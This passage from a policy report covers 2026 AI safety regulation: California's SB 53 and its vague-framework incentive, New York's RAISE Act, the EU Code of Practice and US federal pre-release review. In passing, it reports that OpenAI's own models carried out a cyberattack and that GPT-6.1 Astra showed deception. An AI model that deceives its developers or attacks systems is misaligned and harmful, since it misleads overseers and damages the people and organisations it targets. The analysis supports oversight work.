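The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI broke the law, but both think the law requires too little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor, under which a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, communicates honestly about it and changes it when necessary. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI wrote in August that the state should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that the request followed the attack by OpenAI's own models.

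The law also gives developers an incentive to use the vague wording that Zhu found in companies' revised frameworks. A developer that commits to eight weeks of testing can be fined for stopping after six, but if it commits only to "appropriate" testing, it can stop after two.

A related problem is that OpenAI has two frameworks. The older one, the *Preparedness Framework*, contains both its strictest rule, the halt at the Critical level, and its marginal-risk clause. OpenAI has named the other as its framework under SB 53, and says the *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that may go beyond the law. It could therefore argue that continuing some work on Astra did not breach the framework that California enforces. The state could reasonably reply that SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI's SB 53 framework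 refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who approves a release. No court has decided the question.

There is a case for letting companies write the rules at first. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and publish the evidence, so that later laws can be better informed. On this view the act is a first step, and California still has to build its ability to check what companies tell it.

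California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready.

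Auditors could check whether a company followed its framework, including whether someone signed an approval before the model was released. Audits would not make a vague framework stricter. Legislators would have to do that by setting some of the content themselves, such as a minimum period for outside testing or a rule that nobody may approve their own request for an exception.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

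New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was much stricter and would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

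New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed the state's power to declare a release unlawful on the grounds that the model was too dangerous.

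The European Union comes closer to a rule about the release itself. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withholding it. The company still defines "acceptable", which is also the main weakness of SB 53, but the code does at least require a decision and reasons for it.

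The code contains two lawful ways to move faster. A company can skip independent outside evaluators and some routine report updates if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already fully assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of each risk, create no materially different dangers, and have no known differences that would foreseeably make it riskier. This is a better test than asking whether a release is a minor update. The deception that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra should have disqualified that model.

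The second concerns the report on a model that a company normally gives the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company promptly supplies an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. This delay has most of the features of a well-designed exception: an outside body that judges the company's conduct, a substitute document and a fixed end date. Only the report can be late, and the company must still assess the risks before release.

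European penalties are also much larger. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million, which could exceed the profit from launching a few weeks early.

### Federal review before release

The US has no general law on frontier models, but in 2026 the government began to influence when companies release them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* dates the executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security to 1 June. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and that it disclaimed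 any licensing requirement.

The government soon went further than asking for access. Lawfare reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of conversations with the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office. Stan described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

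OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July, so the restriction lasted weeks at most. It resembled the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have put on their own models, except that officials chose the customers.

### The Pentagon's orders to hurry

While the White House was slowing some releases, the Defense Department was trying to use new models sooner. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum also set up a board to remove barriers to AI adoption, including testing, certification and the approvals that new software needs before it can run on military networks. The board can waive internal requirements that no statute imposes.

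This makes authorised acceleration a standing policy. The board has clear authority, and some of the rules it can waive probably should be waived, since a security approval that takes a year is of little use for a model that the developer replaces in three months. The weakness is that the board's task is to remove delays, so nobody on it has the job of arguing that a particular delay is useful. M-25-21 requires a written risk assessment for a waiver, but that requirement does not apply to national security systems.

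The deadline starts when a model becomes public, so it shortens the military's testing, not the developer's. It can still add to the pressure on developers, because a large customer that wants the newest model within a month rewards whoever releases first. State law offers little protection here, because SB 53 does not count lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

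### Does outside review relieve the pressure?

The argument for government review is that if every company must wait, none loses its place to a rival. Gan's results on a common rule support this argument. In September 2026, Altman asked for federal regulation, and OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

A fixed period of access would also set a minimum time between finishing a model and selling it. Northlake could let officials test Heron while its own biologists were still at work, so a 30-day rule need not lengthen an eight-week review. The rule would mainly affect companies that planned to take less than a month, and it would have made OpenAI's timetable for GPT-4o impossible.

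Critics see the government's control over model releases as opaque. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the administration has in practice created a licensing system, despite the order's assurance that it would not. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that by early November the government was refusing to release information about its framework. Companies cannot prepare for a standard they don't know, and the public cannot tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour. By contrast, when the Food and Drug Administration authorises a medicine for emergency use, it applies four published tests and gives its reasons.

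Secrecy can make the race worse. Suppose two companies finish comparable models on the same day. If officials take 30 days to review each, neither gains an advantage. If they clear one in five days and the other in 30, the second company loses 25 days, and next time it may cut its own tests to make up for a wait it can't predict. Both companies also learn that good relations with officials matter more than a careful review.

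Review can relieve competitive pressure only if it applies equally and companies know the rules in advance. The federal review of 2026 did not reliably meet either condition. It was officially voluntary but compulsory for Anthropic in June, and it set a maximum period of access instead of a minimum. The government did show that it could slow a leading company's release within days, which no state law has yet done. Some details of how models fail should stay secret because attackers could use them, but this doesn't justify withholding the length of the review, the grounds for a refusal or the name of the official who decides.

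In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball describes the administration's framework as self-regulatory and reports that companies have begun to adopt it while state and federal investigations of them widen. If that description is right, the federal system has the same gap as SB 53, and the companies under review will again write many of the rules.
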